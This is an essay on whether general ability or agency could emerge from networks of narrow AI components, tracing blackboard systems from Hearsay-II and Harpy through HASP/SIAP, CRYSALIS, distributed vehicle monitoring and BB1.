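# Could general agency emerge from interconnected narrow AI tools?

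## Tools, agents, general ability and emergence

Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task humans can routinely do, to come from joining many specialised programs. Others fear that such a collection could begin to pursue goals nobody gave it. Both ideas predate today's AI. In the 1970s engineers were already building blackboard systems, in which specialised programs read and wrote partial solutions in a shared store. Interest has returned because language models (neural networks trained on text to produce text) now call outside programs and hand work to one another.

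An early example is a robot from the end of the 1960s. Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave it cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's building blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes Minsky's recollection that the group needed several years to write Move, See, Grasp and "hundreds of other little programs". Seeing was especially hard. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalled that edge-finding failed when another block hid an edge, when the contrast was low, or when the "edge" was only decoration on a surface. Classifying surfaces by texture and shading worked sometimes, but never dependably. The group eventually installed several methods side by side, which made the robot more robust, though Minsky conceded that neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable.

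People make three different claims about machines like this one. The first is that the whole does something no part can, which is true here, since neither Grasp nor See can copy a tower. The second is that the whole is generally capable, which is false, since this robot handled only blocks. The third is that the whole is an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal and changes them when circumstances change. The robot had some claim to being an agent if it looked again and rebuilt when a tower fell over halfway through, but not if it kept releasing blocks into the air where the tower had been.

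Everyday machines show that one of these claims can be true without the others. A pocket calculator can multiply, although none of its logic gates can, since each gate only turns one or two binary signals into another. But the calculator is useless for anything except arithmetic. A search engine returns something helpful on almost any subject, which is a kind of breadth, though strictly it performs one kind of task over many subjects. It acts only when somebody types a query and stops once it has returned the results. A thermostat appears to pursue a goal when it holds a room at twenty degrees through a cold night, but it has no other ability. A self-driving car is a more substantial example, since it can find a way around a closed road but cannot write a letter.

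### Tools, general ability and the controller

A component is any separately built part of a larger system. A tool is a component that does a bounded job when something calls it and does nothing otherwise. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a tool as having no agency and needing something else to invoke it with well-defined parameters. The paper also follows the industry in using "agent" for any language model with access to tools. This usage depends on how a product is built, regardless of how it behaves. A language model that calls a weather service once and prints the answer therefore counts as an agent, though it has shown no agency in the sense defined above.

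General ability means competence across many kinds of task, including tasks the system was not built for. Minsky complained that the chess programs of his day could not recognise text, the text recognisers could not prove theorems, and the theorem provers could not play competent chess. Some of his colleagues suggested fusing such programs into one versatile program, but he wrote that nobody had a good idea of how to do it. Suppose somebody had put all three in one box with a switch on the front. The box would do three jobs, but it could not do a new one that combined them, such as solving a chess problem printed in a newspaper. For that, the recogniser's output would have to be in a form the chess program could use, and the box would need a way to determine that the output should go there.

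Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularized the term AGI, sets a similar standard in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*. He says a general system can apply what it knows to a domain qualitatively different from those its makers prepared it for. He accepts that generality has limits. People would do badly in a 275-dimensional maze, but he still considers them general compared with the AI systems then in commercial use.

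The controller is the part of a system that decides which component acts next. It may be a fixed schedule, a person, one of the components, or a rule such as an auction. With repeats allowed, ten tools can be used in 1,000 different sequences of three steps or a million sequences of six, and nearly all of them are useless for any given task. Adding tools therefore expands what a system could do in principle, but how it does on an unfamiliar task depends on whether the controller picks a good sequence. When a connected system does something impressive, the controller is the obvious place to look for the ability.

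### What makes something an agent

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what agency is, and the disagreement affects whether a network could have it.

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and goals if crediting it with them is a reliable way to predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume that it is trying to win than to trace its circuits. Dennett counted even a thermostat as a minimal case. Minsky made a related point in *The World of Blocks*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he imagined a tower-building process called Builder inside a child's mind. Builder seems to know how to build towers when observed from outside, but it contains only switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky used "agency" for the outside view and "agent" for the inside view. These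 terms are confusing today because his agents are mindless components, most of which would now count as tools.

Other writers treat agency as a capacity inside the system. Miehling and colleagues set three conditions for functional agency: the system generates actions toward an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes so as to keep up its performance. They exclude the thermostat, which has no representation of what its switch does. If an electrician swapped the heating and cooling wires, it would go on chilling a cold room indefinitely. An advanced robotic gripper passes because it adjusts its grip when one of its fingers stops responding properly. The conditions concern freedom in choosing means, so a system can meet all of them while serving a goal that a human gave it.

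Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, don't set a single threshold for agency but list seven capacities that each come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva that swims toward light and dodges threats has a little, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Chai and Railton also point out that agency evolved in nature from components that were not agents, and that an organised group may itself be capable of agency, as a company arguably is. Evolution shows that agency can arise from such components, but it is weaker evidence that connecting them is enough, because natural selection also eliminated unsuccessful arrangements over a very long time.

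Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is something people attribute to one another and tie to accountability, rather than a property of an individual. The same system can therefore count as an agent for one observer and not for another. They cite an experiment in which some participants credited a chatbot with agency and others did not. They also see a motive for describing models as "increasingly agentic", since the company that built a model may escape blame if the model is considered the agent.

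That warning about blame seems right to me as a matter of law and politics, but it leaves a question about behaviour untouched.

A network of trading programs that finds a second broker after the first cuts it off will do so whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The capacity account has a practical advantage because anyone can test a system by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it finds another way to the same result. Dennett's account will usually lead to the same conclusion, because predicting a system by its goals works best when the system keeps adjusting its behavior to reach them.

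### Weak and strong emergence

An emergent property, as the term is used here, is one that no component has and that the whole has because of how its components interact. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau called a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their surroundings but can be found only by simulating the system step by step.

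The standard illustration of emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The cells never move, yet one pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Everything about the glider follows from the rules, but there is no general shortcut for working out what an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually do.

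David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), called a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. He thought consciousness was the one clear case. The behaviour of connected software follows from the programs, their inputs, the connections and the timing, so if general ability or goal pursuit appeared in a network, it would be weakly emergent at most. It could still cause trouble, because an engineer could test every component separately, find nothing wrong, and discover the new behaviour only by running the whole network.

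### Minsky, Vinge and Goertzel

Minsky gave the best-known statement of the claim. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* he proposed that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself", provided they join "in certain very special ways". He insisted on checking at every step that no part was itself intelligent, since otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. This check is also useful for judging modern systems, because a network with a capable language model at its centre may owe its abilities to that one component.

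Most of the difficulty lies in Minsky's proviso that the agents be joined in special ways. Singh reports that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments. Singh also warns against taking "society" too literally, since people are general-purpose, while Minsky's agents are highly specialised and mostly too simple to understand one another's languages.

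In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) described a version with no builder. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". Including the users adds millions of people to the network, which breaks Minsky's rule. Vinge's evidence was that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that administrators exchanged on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. That is a fair example of people and machines doing together what neither could do alone, but it gives no mechanism by which the network would acquire a goal.

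Goertzel's version falls between a designed mind and an accidental one. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he started from Minsky's society of mind but disagreed with Minsky about emergence, which Goertzel thought was as important as the intelligence of the individual agents. In the late 1990s he tried to build Webmind, a set of cooperating agents spread across the internet, but the company ran out of money in 2001. His later OpenCog project kept tighter control, with several algorithms rewriting one shared store of knowledge, and he acknowledged that it resembled a blackboard system. SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI services can buy work from each other, has no central controller. Goertzel told VentureBeat in *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* that he did not want an "expert committee" to fix how the services communicate, and that participants would vote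 on it instead.

Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, call such a decentralised network "a potentially viable route" to AGI and recognise that it needs a way to tell good contributors from bad. They propose scoring members by other members' ratings, with each rating weighted by the rater's own reputation. They acknowledge that this is circular, because assigning reputation well takes AI, which is supposed to come from the network. In trials, they computed scores for members of existing networks, including the Steemit social network and the Ethereum blockchain. The simplest calculation gave a very few members very high scores and the rest zero, so they switched to a logarithmic scale. These results concern reputation and provide no evidence that general intelligence emerges from the network.

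More recent writers have revived the claim for language models. Supporters of the patchwork AGI hypothesis expect AGI to appear first in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI alone. Miehling and colleagues argue that system-level agency can emerge from much simpler agents, though they support this mainly with analogies from psychology and neuroscience. They also say that such emergence is not automatic and that designers must provide for it.

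When a designer assembles components for a purpose, as Minsky's group did, a new ability in the whole shows that the design worked. It is weak evidence for unplanned emergence, in which a system gains an ability or goal that nobody arranged for. Many real systems combine design with unplanned emergence. Miehling and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent breaks up a human's task and sets a subgoal for the next agent, which may do the same. Somebody designed the chain, but the human's instruction constrains each successive subgoal less.

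### Four questions for every case

1. *Does the whole do what no part can?* This is the easiest test to pass. Minsky's *Glossary and Bibliography* describes computer science itself as the study of how societies of parts accomplish what the parts cannot do separately, and by that standard nearly every working program qualifies. The comparison has to include the best single component, given the same information and running time.

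2. *Does it do so on tasks it was not built for?* A longer list of built-in jobs does not count. The evidence has to come from a kind of task that the designers did not prepare for, without their rewriting the components or the connections to suit it.

3. *Does it keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change?* Somebody has to block the usual route, or change what an action does, and watch for a new route to the same result. Repeating a fixed response, however complicated, fails the test.

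4. *Does the choice of what to do next come from a designer, from one component or from the interaction?* If a designer fixed the order in advance, the system is an assembly, however able. If one component chooses, any agency may belong to that component, and the others may simply be its tools. Only when the choice arises from the interaction, and no single part accounts for it, does a case support the claim that connection itself produced an agent.

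## Hearsay-II and the first blackboard system, 1971–1980

Blackboard systems grew out of an effort to make computers understand speech. In 1971 Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie-Mellon University, led a study group that advised DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, on whether to fund this work. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, says the original idea was a system that could follow 10,000 words over a telephone by 1973. The group thought three years was too short and proposed five, with a much easier target. Cooperative speakers would talk into a good microphone in a quiet room, using about 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. A system could mishear individual words as long as its "semantic error", the share of sentences it misunderstood, stayed below 10 percent. The group gave even this easier target only a "moderate chance of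 success".

Carnegie-Mellon's speech group demonstrated its first system, Hearsay-I, in June 1972. It had separate programs for sounds, grammar and meaning. In one task, which involved chess, the meaning program used the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, credits Hearsay-I with introducing the blackboard, through which these programs communicated. But Hearsay-I handled fewer than 100 words. In 1973 the group began work on Hearsay-II, which turned the blackboard into a general framework for combining specialised programs. The fullest account is *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980).

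### Why speech seemed to need many kinds of knowledge

A speaker turns an intention into a sentence, the sentence into words, and the words into sounds. Errors can enter at every stage, through an odd choice of word, a slurred consonant or a noise in the room. The listener works backwards through the same stages and can add new errors. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", and so is left with four possible phrases: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings". The sounds may never show which phrase is right, but grammar or the topic of conversation might.

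A program with twenty candidates for each word of a seven-word sentence must choose among 1.28 billion possible sentences. Each kind of knowledge could rule out only some of them, and each was unreliable because nobody had a complete theory of how people pronounce words or put sentences together. The designers therefore wanted to apply every kind of knowledge to partial guesses as early as possible, so that one program could catch another's mistake before the system had built much on it.

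### How the blackboard worked

The Hearsay-II blackboard had several levels, from short segments of sound through syllables, words and word sequences up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, such as the claim that the word "by" occupied a certain fifth of a second. Each hypothesis had a label, a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Two hypotheses at the same level competed if they covered the same stretch of time, and the blackboard could hold many competitors at once.

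Specialised programs called knowledge sources added and changed hypotheses. Each had a condition that described when it could contribute and an action that made the contribution. The condition for the word-finding program, for instance, was the appearance of a new syllable hypothesis, and its action was to propose words containing that syllable. No knowledge source called another directly. Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, explain that each one had to work without presuming that any other existed. Many people were writing them, and the group wanted to swap them in and out to see which ones helped.

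A blackboard monitor started the work of the knowledge sources by watching for changes to the blackboard. Each source had a predefined set of relevant kinds of change, and when one occurred, the monitor put that source's condition program in a queue. If the condition program then found what it was searching for, it added the source's action to the queue as well. That action changed the blackboard, the monitor detected the change, and the cycle repeated.

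Hearsay-II's queue often held more than 200 pending tasks, far more than the computer could run (Erman and Lesser, 1978). The system's controller, a scheduler, gave each task a priority and ran the one with the highest. To estimate how useful a task would be, it used the hypotheses that had triggered the task and a rough description of what the task was likely to add. It also took into account how credible and how long the best existing hypotheses were in that part of the recording, and how much work had been done since they last improved. The scheduler contained no information about particular knowledge sources, so programmers could add new ones without rewriting the scheduler.

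### One sentence, step by step

The test task was to search a collection of abstracts of AI papers by asking questions aloud. Erman and colleagues give a worked example in which someone asks "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a question that takes two and a quarter seconds to say.

The early steps ran in a fixed order. One program cut the sound into segments and scored each against 98 speech-sound labels. Another grouped the segments into likely syllable types. The word-finding program looked these up in a pronouncing dictionary and placed 90 words on the blackboard, of which only four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". It missed "any" and "Feigenbaum".

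Another program joined neighbouring words when the grammar allowed them side by side. It produced four fragments: "are" at the start (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The parser, which checked word strings against the full grammar, accepted all four as possible pieces of a sentence.

A prediction program then used the grammar to list the 292 words that could follow an opening "are", and a verification program compared them with the recording and rejected 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" had the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", had 65. A system that always committed to the best match so far would have been stuck with "Are Reddy".

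Hearsay-II kept both and moved to another part of the sentence, because its scheduler also selected fragments that looked nearly as good. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman". Of these, 24 passed the acoustic check, and "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating, 80, compared with 70 for "Weizenbaum". "Reddy" had a higher rating, 85, but "Feigenbaum" covered a much longer stretch of sound, and the scheduler took length into account. Hearsay-II therefore stayed at that end of the sentence and tried "by", "about", "cite" and "not" before "Feigenbaum and Feldman".

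Ten words could come before "by", and one of them, "any", was already on the blackboard from work on the other end of the sentence. When the joining program attached "any", it also found that the word ended the phrase "are any". It checked that the combination was grammatical and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence, rated 85.

This happened at step 25. The stopping program then discarded several dozen hypotheses that could no longer beat this sentence, and the scheduler spent eleven more steps on remaining alternatives such as "Are Reddy cited by". None led to a better sentence, and the stopping program ended the search at step 38. A final knowledge source translated the sentence into a database command that narrowed the current list of papers to those by the two authors.

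This passes the easiest of the four tests in the previous section, because the whole system did something that none of its parts could do alone. The word-finding program missed a third of the sentence, and the grammar had no access to the sound. The system found the missing words only because one program proposed them and another checked them. But the programmers had planned all of this. They wrote the merging step for this purpose, and the system used it in about half of the runs with this grammar. About 80 percent of the mergers were correct.

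### What the tests found

Connecting the programs was not enough to make them work. The first complete configuration ran in January 1976 and got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong, with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The group then spent about six months building a second set of knowledge sources, which Erman and Lesser describe as almost entirely new. The new system was running by September 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. By the end of the year, after slight improvements, it misunderstood 9 percent of its test sentences and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. Both configurations used a blackboard, a monitor and a scheduler, and most of the improvement came from what people put into that framework and how they arranged it.

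The 9 percent error rate is a rough figure because it represents only two misunderstandings in 23 sentences, all new to the system and spoken by one person. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 28 percent. Other tests with the same grammar and vocabulary found higher error rates. Erman and colleagues report 11.8 percent on 34 sentences, and Reddy reports 16 percent on about 100 sentences from the training data, even though a system should do better on those than on new ones. The versions tested were not identical, but the true rate was probably somewhat above 9 percent, and the system may have missed DARPA's target.

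The group also tested the system without the scheduler. It ran every condition program, then every action those programs had requested, and repeated the cycle without ranking anything. It got at least one word wrong in 48 percent of sentences, compared with 29 percent with the scheduler, which also cut processing time by more than half. These figures come from an earlier stage of development, so only the difference between them matters. The order of actions affected accuracy as well as speed because a poor order could use up the system's limited time and memory before it found the right sentence.

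In the Hearsay-II experiments, the same specialist programs did much better or much worse depending on which one ran next. This is the clearest experimental result in the Hearsay-II papers on what connecting the programs contributes.

Hearsay-II normally began from its most credible fragments, wherever in the sentence they lay. In a second experiment, the group made it begin at the left and work rightwards, and errors rose from 33 to 53 percent. Two other DARPA contractors, the Stanford Research Institute and the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, had found that some left-to-right searches did better. Erman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the size of the fragments, because the other groups started from single words, whose ratings were unreliable. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words, so its freedom to begin anywhere was useful only once another program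 had found good places to begin.

That freedom did harm at the lower levels. In earlier versions, any promising sound segment or syllable could immediately trigger work at the levels above and below it, but the ratings were too poor to support this. Even at the word level, the word-finding program proposed only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and it ranked a correct word between fourth and fifth on average among some twenty competitors. A scheduler that followed the best-rated hypothesis would therefore usually follow a wrong one. The group gave up flexible ordering for the early stages and made the system finish all the segments, then all the syllables, then the words, which is why the worked example starts with a fixed sequence.

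Erman and Lesser describe a simulation of an early version of Hearsay-II running on many processors at once. The programmers had added locks to the blackboard to stop one program from changing a hypothesis while another was using it. The system did only four to six processors' worth of work at a time with the locks on, and fourteen with them off. The programmers had expected accuracy to suffer without the locks, since programs would sometimes act on out-of-date information, but it stayed as good as before. A changed hypothesis usually triggered the affected program again, and it redid its work. In other cases, a different program corrected the mistake.

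No single program had this tolerance for stale information, and nobody had set out to build it. It fits the previous section's definition of weak emergence and shows that unplanned properties can be helpful. But the effect was small, since it made the system more robust at its existing task without adding new kinds of tasks or goals.

### Harpy

Carnegie-Mellon had a second system, Harpy, in the same competition. Bruce Lowerre built it for his doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), after comparing the designs of Hearsay-I and Dragon. His colleague James Baker had built Dragon around a single probabilistic network. Harpy kept the single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

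Before Harpy processed any speech, a compiler program built its knowledge into a network. The compiler laid out every sentence the grammar allowed as a path through a graph of words. It then replaced each word with a smaller graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, this took 13 hours of computing and produced a network of 15,000 nodes. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound.

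Harpy worked through the recording from left to right. At each segment it extended all the paths it was following and dropped any whose score fell too far behind the best, so it kept more paths when the sound was ambiguous than when one path was clearly ahead. It typically examined only about 3 percent of the network. This method, now known as beam search, needs no scheduler because there is only one kind of step.

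Erman and colleagues reproduce the following results from the official end of the DARPA programme in September 1976. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") was Bolt Beranek and Newman's system, and SDC stands for the System Development Corporation.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 9% and 26% (two grammars) | 85 |
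| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met DARPA's target, and it used about a third of Hearsay-II's computation, though minor changes over the next three months brought Hearsay-II down to about 60 million instructions. Harpy was still slow. KubeDojo gives its speed as 80 times real time on the group's computer, which means about three and a half minutes for an average test sentence. The results in the bottom two rows are less informative than they look because those systems faced harder languages. In HWIM's travel-planning task, an average of 196 words could come next at any point, compared with 33 in Harpy's task.

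Erman and colleagues call the accuracy results for Harpy and Hearsay-II directly comparable, because both systems ran on the same tasks and test data. But on 22 sentences, the difference between Harpy's 5 percent error rate and Hearsay-II's 9 percent is a single sentence. Hearsay-II's 26 percent error rate came from a test with a more complex grammar than Harpy used, so it shouldn't count against Hearsay-II here. Reddy's figure of 16 percent for Hearsay-II, on about 100 sentences, is better evidence that Harpy was more accurate, since he says that test used Harpy's grammar.

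Hearsay-II's developers give three explanations for Harpy's better performance. The first is that Harpy was more efficient, so it could keep weak-looking paths alive for longer. Hearsay-II had to prune early to save computation and sometimes threw away the right answer. The second is that Harpy had much better rules for the sounds at word boundaries. They regard this as a historical accident, since Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. The third is that the group had debugged and tuned Harpy far more. Harpy's test runs took little computation and its design had settled early, whereas Hearsay-II went through a massive reorganisation a few weeks before the deadline.

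Harpy also combined different kinds of knowledge, so none of these explanations counts against doing that. Its network contained grammar, pronunciation and word-boundary rules, and it used the same sound-segmenting program as Hearsay-II. But it had no separate components that interacted while the system ran. People and a compiler had worked out the interactions beforehand. The comparison is therefore between two ways of combining knowledge, and the one with less interaction won on this task. Nobody reran the test after giving Hearsay-II the same rules and the same amount of tuning, so it is unknown how much of Harpy's win came from its design and how much from tuning and better rules.

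The task also suited Harpy, because every legal sentence could be written down in advance and fitted into one network. Erman and colleagues expected trouble with richer languages, because the network would grow very large and each new kind of knowledge would have to take the form of a graph. Reddy was more hopeful and thought that storing most of the network on disk would get around the size problem. By 1980, nobody had tested either prediction on a harder task.

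### The price of generality

Hearsay-II's developers acknowledged a weakness in their approach under the heading "Generality Impedes Specialization and Limits Power". The blackboard worked well for exchanging results between knowledge sources, but poorly for the internal work of each one. Most knowledge sources used private data structures for that work, and attempts to move it onto the blackboard either failed or slowed the system intolerably. In the most striking case, Erman and Lesser report that the parser ran about a hundred times faster once it stopped keeping its partial results on the blackboard.

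They reached a similar conclusion about independence. A program written without assumptions about the others has to keep checking whether its information is still valid, and the overhead of these checks outweighed their benefit. In practice, the programmers let each knowledge source rely on some facts about the kind of processing the others did. This made the knowledge sources less interchangeable than originally planned, though the group could still add and remove them without much trouble.

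Hearsay-II's framework was general in the way that a programming language is, but the running system did not have general ability. Although the design began with speech, by 1980 other researchers had applied the framework to protein crystals, photographs, errand planning and a model of human reading. Engineers have recently built blackboards in which language models act as the knowledge sources. But people had to write new knowledge sources each time. The speech group had written about 40, each of which took one or two people between two months and three years. The finished system could not interpret a photograph, or even a spoken question outside its grammar, so it fails the test of doing tasks it was not built for.

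### Where the goal was

Hearsay-II turned from "are" to "and Feldman" because of the ratings, the lengths of the fragments and the other tasks in the queue, not because anyone had scripted the move. A different recording would have produced a different order. In that sense, the choice of what to do next did arise from interaction. The system could also change its approach when it ran into difficulty. If the search stalled, a special knowledge source lowered the standard for new words so that the word-finding program would propose more of them. If an error kept the system from building the sentence from one correct fragment, it could sometimes do so from another.

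This gives Hearsay-II a slight claim to be an agent, within the few seconds of a recording. But its programmers chose the goal and wrote it into the scheduler and the stopping program. The scheduler's formula defined a useful action as one that helped to recognise the utterance. The group set the relative priorities of different knowledge sources by watching training runs, and did not change them during the tests. The stopping program defined when the job was done. It ended the search when no remaining hypothesis seemed able to beat the best sentence, or when the system had used up a time or memory allowance that the group had based on similar sentences.

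The knowledge sources created hypotheses, rated them and triggered one another in orders that no programmer had planned, but they could not change the scheduler's criteria for usefulness. Later designers gave blackboard systems more influence over how they were controlled, which makes it harder to locate the goal in one place.

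## The control problem in later blackboard systems, 1978–1995

The control problem is how to choose which component acts next. Hearsay-II used one scheduler with fixed criteria. Later designers tried layered rules, explicit goals and multiple schedulers, and eventually added a separate blackboard for control decisions.

### HASP/SIAP and control by events

One of the first successors to Hearsay-II was designed to detect submarines by sound. In 1972, researchers at Stanford and a company called Systems Control began studying whether AI could interpret sound from hydrophones (underwater microphones), because conventional statistical processing looked too expensive. Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues recount in *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (1982) that the team spent much of the first year finding out what would not work. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program, identified molecules by systematically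 generating candidate structures and discarding the bad ones, but the ocean was too messy for that method. The team then adapted the Hearsay-II design. The first program, HASP, relied on people to pick out and describe the lines in the sound spectrum. Its follow-on, SIAP, automated that stage between 1976 and 1980.

The blackboard's levels ran from line segments through sets of harmonics and sources of noise, such as propellers, up to whole vessels. HASP/SIAP kept three lists instead of Hearsay-II's long queue of competing actions. The first held events, meaning new data and recent changes to the blackboard. The second held problems, mostly evidence that should appear if a hypothesis was right. The third held appointments to run a particular knowledge source at a particular time. On each cycle, the program handled any appointments that were due, then checked whether a new event settled an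 outstanding problem. It then picked an event to focus on and called the knowledge sources suited to that type of event, until the event list was empty.

Nii and colleagues show the program weighing four possible classes for a vessel, which they call Cherry, Iris, Tulip and Poppy. The program detected a new sound whose frequency had a known mechanical ratio to that of a sound already assigned to the vessel, like the ratio between the frequencies of a shaft and its propeller. Cherry's weight then rose to 8.4, compared with 6.9 for Iris. But a Cherry's propeller noise should also have had a certain pattern, which the program had not yet detected. The program added the missing pattern to its problem list and continued with other work.

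Three layers of rules made these choices. Specialists at the bottom changed the hypothesis, two "activators" above them chose which specialists to call, and a strategy module at the top chose where to focus. People wrote all three layers, drawing mainly on the expertise of a recently retired military officer. Nii and colleagues concluded that a control strategy is itself "another type of domain-dependent knowledge". If they are right, anyone who applies a blackboard system to a new field needs new knowledge about how to choose each step, as well as new specialists.

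The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, compared the system with two expert sonar analysts between December 1976 and March 1978. In the first experiment, which used data derived from real ocean events, the system detected and classified vessels about as well as an expert, though MITRE called the scene "restricted". In the second, the system had to combine data from several hydrophone arrays, and MITRE judged that it understood the scene as well as the first analyst and more thoroughly than the second. The third tested SIAP's automatic processing. The system's description of the scene was similar to the analysts', but it reported significantly more contacts.

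Those extra contacts came from an existing signal-processing program that SIAP's sponsor had insisted on using. The program smoothed away useful clues and broke some wide bands of sound into several narrow lines. The team largely fixed the problem by adding rules that used context to decide which lines belonged together. So even within one task, swapping a component meant writing new rules to accommodate it.

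The system's builders helped write the published account, which reports MITRE's verdicts but no error rates or vessel count. The account is decent evidence that a blackboard system could match a specialist at a specialist's job, but no evidence of competence at anything else.

### CRYSALIS and control from the top

Robert Engelmore and Allan Terry described a stricter hierarchy in 1979. Their program, CRYSALIS, worked on protein crystallography, in which researchers pass X-rays through a crystal and compute a three-dimensional map of where its electrons are. CRYSALIS tried to fit the protein's known chain of amino acids into this map.

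CRYSALIS's strategy rules examined the state of the whole solution and picked a task, such as finding a recognisable landmark in the map or extending the chain from a landmark already found. Task rules then chose the knowledge sources for that task and their order. HASP/SIAP also had layers, but the latest events mostly determined what it did next, while CRYSALIS worked downwards from an assessment of the solution. This reduced the work of choosing each step, because the program considered only the few knowledge sources relevant to the current task. However, it could not follow up a promising clue elsewhere in the map until the strategy rules reached it. CRYSALIS automated only part of the interpretation, and its order of work came from crystallographers' practice.

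### Control without a central view

Each of these programs kept everything known so far on one blackboard. In *Distributed Interpretation* (1980), Victor Lesser and Lee Erman, both from the Hearsay-II group, used several blackboards instead. They connected three complete copies of Hearsay-II in a partly simulated network and gave each copy a different but overlapping segment of a real recording. Each copy had its own blackboard and scheduler, and the copies exchanged only high-level partial results. No central scheduler assigned their work.

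The network still recognised sentences. When the experimenters made the communication channel unreliable, performance declined gradually, even with about half of the messages lost, because a copy that missed a neighbour's result could often compensate by doing more computation.

The three copies therefore coordinated without a central view, which counts against the assumption that a network needs a central controller. But they had the same knowledge sources, grammar and definition of success. They converged because they were all trying to solve the same problem, and a phrase that fitted a neighbour's phrase was more likely to be right. The experiment divided the data among identical systems, so it did not test whether components with different skills or aims would settle on a common course.

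Speech offered few ways to vary the conditions, so Lesser, by then at the University of Massachusetts, and Daniel Corkill built a simulator called the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. Its nodes were blackboard systems spread over a region that tracked vehicles by sound. Davis noted in a workshop report of the time that the purpose was to evaluate several design parameters of such networks.

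The testbed also made goals explicit, whereas in Hearsay-II the aim of extending a promising phrase was implicit in the ratings. A hypothesis about a vehicle's location could generate a separate entry, a goal to find where the vehicle was a moment later, within the distance it could have covered. A planner then raised the priority of any pending action that might satisfy the goal, including low-level work on sounds from that area. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) reports that the system reasoned from goals whenever it could generate one and from the data otherwise.

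Nodes could send each other goals as well as hypotheses, and the experimenters could set how much weight a node gave to its neighbours' requests compared with its own plans. If a node gave those requests too much weight, it might drop good work to track a nonexistent vehicle that a neighbour had reported from noisy data, a problem the researchers called distraction. If it gave them too little, it might repeat work its neighbours had already done.

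These goals were a small step towards agency, since a node could adopt a goal that no person had typed in. But each goal was a request to find or confirm part of a vehicle's track. The designers had fixed the kinds of goal in advance, and the interaction between nodes determined only which goals arose and when.

### BB1 and the control blackboard

Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford took the idea further in the mid-1980s with BB1. She treated control as a problem like any other, to be solved by knowledge sources writing on a blackboard. BB1 had a domain blackboard for the task and a control blackboard for the plan of work. Control knowledge sources posted strategies, which were broad plans, and focuses, which were preferences such as "favour actions that anchor long helices". One scheduler rated domain and control actions together, so BB1 needed no second scheduler to supervise the first.

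Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe BB1's cycle as three steps. BB1 first carries out the chosen action, which changes one of the two blackboards. It then adds any newly triggered actions to its agenda and rates every action there against the current control plan. Finally, it schedules the highest-rated action that is ready to run. If the first step has changed the control plan, the second step rates actions by different criteria than in the previous cycle, which was impossible in Hearsay-II.

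Their example comes from PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the shapes of proteins. PROTEAN had to arrange the helices in a fragment of the lac repressor, a bacterial protein that binds to DNA. "Anchoring" a helix meant finding where it could lie relative to a fixed reference, in this case Helix 1. "Yoking" two helices meant using the constraints between them to narrow down both positions.

By cycle 27, two focuses from PROTEAN's plan were active, one favouring anchoring and the other favouring yoking. The highest-rated action on the agenda, at 196, was to yoke Helix 2 with Helix 3, but it could not run because Helix 3 had no anchor yet. The scheduler therefore ran the highest-rated action that was ready, at 92, which was to anchor Helix 2 to Helix 1.

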